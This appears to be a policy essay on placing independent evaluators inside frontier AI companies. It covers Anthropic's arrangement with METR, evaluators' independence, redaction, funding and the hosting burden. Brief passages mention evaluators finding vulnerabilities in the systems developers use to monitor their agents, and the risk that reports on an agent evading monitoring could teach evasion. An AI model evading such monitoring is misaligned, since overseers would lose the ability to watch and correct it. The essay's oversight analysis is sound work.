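Narrower questions partly avoid this problem. METR's *Updates* lists two engagements in which evaluators attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, and another spent three weeks at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both engagements uncovered new vulnerabilities. A developer can confirm a vulnerability by reproducing it, so the finding depends much less on the evaluator's judgement than an opinion about an early warning threshold does.

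### Embedding evaluators

These evaluators all came for a particular job, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and has nearly the same access as the company's own risk staff. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to slow down the improvement of AI models. Krywko reports that Amodei proposed embedding evaluators at the companies so that outsiders could verify a slowdown, and promised that evaluators at Anthropic could publish their findings.

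Verifying a slowdown would take different skills from testing a model. An evaluator would have to find out how much computing power the company used for training and notice any it hadn't reported. This work is closer to forensic accounting.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They called on all frontier developers to embed evaluators under five conditions. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and people who run or work for evaluation organisations and could gain work from the proposal.

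Anthropic announced its first steps on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says that the METR team has six people, that Anthropic gave them company hardware and workspace, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

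| What the Forum's signatories want | What Anthropic has arranged |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer | METR lives on donations, but Anthropic can redact its reports. Accenture is also a business partner |
| Several organisations with different expertise | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with Hugging Face and others in early talks |
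| Openness about methods, access and terms, with redaction only to protect listed interests and within a time limit | METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted its November assessment, and whether this mattered |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Donations protect METR's income but not its access |
| The access of highly privileged employees, including frank conversations with staff | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors |

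Accenture is the most doubtful case. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude and train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. Accenture can supply far more people than a nonprofit, but it would struggle to meet the Forum's first condition because it has so much business that depends on Claude.

The third condition is weaker than it seems because it lets a developer protect interests such as intellectual property, which could easily include information that would help a competitor build better models. Anthropic might therefore have been able to make many of the same redactions under the Forum's terms.

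OpenAI has also let in outside evaluators, but for the shorter and narrower jobs described above. The White House Accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator at each company, but does not call for embedding evaluators.

Governor Newsom assembled a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether California should require embedded evaluators at developers of the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). A legal requirement to accept evaluators would change their relationship with developers more than any of the voluntary terms, because a developer could no longer respond to a bad report by ending the arrangement. It would also require many more evaluators, since companies that have never invited any would have to take them.

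### Whether embedded evaluators stay independent

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, fears that evaluators with a badge and a desk will start to join Friday staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedding, METR was still willing to voice disagreement about the early warning threshold. That was too soon to test the objection, which is about friendships that take months to form. A company could rotate the individual evaluators while keeping the same organisation, much as US rules make the partner who leads a listed company's audit step aside after five years. But rotation loses experience. The Hugging Face team understood far more on its third visit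 than on its first, and a new team each time would have had to start again.

Keeping evaluators at a distance would protect their independence but make them less useful. Chiodo himself wants auditors to have access to staff, and the Hugging Face case supports this. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put together the data, which they could hardly have worked out from the transcripts.

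A reasonable compromise might be to embed the people who collect the evidence and have colleagues outside the company review their conclusions. The outside reviewers would have no friendships with the developer's staff to influence their judgment. They would still need access to confidential evidence, so the developer would have to agree to that access at the start.

### Redaction

Chiodo thinks a developer that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei replies that Anthropic could withhold security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this distinction will hold, because she expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

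Some redaction is necessary. A report on how an agent evaded a company's monitoring could teach others to do the same, and customers don't expect outsiders to publish their data. But the same fact can be both commercially valuable and embarrassing to the company. Competitors would be interested in figures on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but readers also need those figures to judge whether the company has crossed its own threshold.

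METR's right to disclose that a redaction mattered is a useful safeguard, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Letting someone else see the full text would be a stronger safeguard. The Forum's signatories want evaluators to communicate directly with company boards, and a government body could also receive the unredacted report. The public still could not check the evidence, but a company could no longer hide a serious finding from everyone with power over the company.

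Evaluators who hold these secrets also become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An organisation with access to several competing developers needs its own security staff, an expense that a small research group may not have planned for.

### The need to be invited back

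Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed both of the state's new laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". She thinks contracts between evaluators and the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest.

Wijk and colleagues partly confirm this in a footnote. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no money from OpenAI, so payment can't have caused the pressure. But an evaluator that works for free still needs access, and METR also needed $400,000 in credits.

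Anthropic gave METR more access in October despite METR's unfavourable review in May. Criticism may even make an evaluator's later approval more valuable to a developer. But this is one company's reaction, and Anthropic had publicly committed to outside evaluation. A company that cared less about its reputation for safety might choose someone else, as X did when it replaced FTI.

#### Ideological ties

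Some critics think shared beliefs are a bigger problem than money. Many people in AI safety, at both developers and evaluators, came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long seen advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. Cotra, for example, used to work for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety research.

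This could bias an evaluator in either direction. Someone who expects a catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while someone who shares the outlook of Anthropic's staff may believe them too readily. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low but that the warning threshold may have been crossed, so its published conclusions don't clearly lean either way. An evaluator's beliefs probably matter most when the evidence has several plausible interpretations and least when the evaluator is looking for a vulnerability.

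Excluding people for their beliefs would remove much of the field's expertise. Adding evaluators with different views would be better. The Forum's letter shows that people with different views can agree on terms. Its signatories include both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI will develop more like an ordinary technology.

### Who should pay and who should choose

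In the simplest system, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator. This arrangement can start quickly, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost. Most financial audits work this way. But a company can shop around for a lenient evaluator, and a rule against fees that depend on the result doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator can still lose next year's contract.

**Donations** avoid the problem of fees but bring in the donors' priorities. METR is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing any conflicts it can't remove. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. Few other evaluators could count on such support, and donors can lose interest.

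**Pooled or public funding** would be steadier. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, or the government could pay directly. If six embedded evaluators each worked 220 days a year at $2,000 a day (both figures are illustrative), they would cost $2.64 million a year. Computing could cost much more. At the Hugging Face investigation's rate of about $67,000 a day, 220 days of work would use nearly $15 million of credits. Routine work would probably use less, but if the fund paid only salaries, evaluators would have to ask the developer for free computing.

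The best evidence for **assignment of evaluators by a third party** comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Some factories went on choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

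The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it doesn't show how much each change mattered. Pollution readings are also easy to repeat, while two honest experts can disagree about an early warning threshold. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, but few teams can assess a frontier developer. An assigning body might have only one or two available, and they might already be working for a competitor.

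Cooling-off periods stop people from auditing a company they have just left or joining one they have just audited. They reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they also shrink an already small field, as California's abandoned 12-month rule would have done. A ban on moving from evaluator to developer seems more valuable than a ban on the reverse move, since a former employee knows where to look and can disclose the connection.

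**Using several evaluators at once** would make it harder for a developer to rely on one favourable report, particularly if each evaluator could publish its disagreements. Suppose each evaluator has a 40% chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are unrelated, two evaluators would both miss it only 16% of the time. But if both receive the same incomplete transcripts, they may miss it for the same reason. The second evaluator should therefore choose its own data and, where possible, use a different AI model to analyse it.

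Of these remedies, third-party assignment with pooled funding would most reduce the developer's influence over the evaluator, but it would require a law or an agreement between competitors. Developers could invite a second evaluator now.

### What hosting costs the developer

Evaluators also take up the developer's staff time. OpenAI hasn't published how many hours its staff spent on the Hugging Face investigation, but the report describes enough of the work to make a rough estimate. The person-days below are illustrative.

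| Work for OpenAI's staff | What the report describes | Person-days (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Nine researchers | 4.5 |
| Assembling data | Transcripts in several batches and a copy of the message board | 10 |
| Checking data | A repeat of the completeness check on 2,000 messages, and exact times for 20 actions | 3 |
| Reviewing drafts | Four rounds of comments or redactions | 12 |
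| Hosting | Six days on site, with accounts and higher usage limits to arrange | 6 |
| **Total** | | **35.5** |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's staff spent about two days for each day that an investigator spent on site. That is little time for a company of OpenAI's size, but much of it came from people who were still investigating the incident themselves. OpenAI at first declined to assemble a fuller set of transcripts because it would have taken too long.

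Embedding should reduce some of this work, because evaluators with their own access to internal systems can find data without asking an engineer, but they will still have questions. If each of six evaluators took up an hour of staff time a day (an illustrative figure), together they would use a little less than one full-time employee's hours. Four such teams would use about three employees' hours. The developer can spread that load by appointing a coordinator, as long as the coordinator arranges conversations with engineers and doesn't answer for them.

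An outside evaluation would be a much greater burden on a small developer. If only two people understand how it trained its model, those two would have to answer all the evaluator's questions. The company might reasonably ask for a short visit with a fixed list of questions, and the evaluator would then have to explain in its report what it had no time to examine.

### How far a few cases can go

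METR took part in every engagement described here, each with the developer's consent. Companies that refuse evaluators produce no case reports, so these cases probably show developers at their most cooperative. An evaluator has published an unwelcome conclusion and kept its access, so the cases are good evidence that this is possible. They can't show how often evaluators soften their findings, because outsiders see only the published version.

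The case reports also don't measure how much the evaluators missed. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but both organisations may have overlooked the same danger. The Hugging Face team could estimate how much of the agents' activity it had seen, but had no similar way to estimate how many important events its AI analysts had missed.

The cases are an even weaker guide to how an average team would do. Cotra, Greenblatt and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, are well-known specialists in AI risk, and developers have reasons to respond to them. If the law required evaluators at every frontier developer, many of the evaluators would be less experienced and unknown to the companies.
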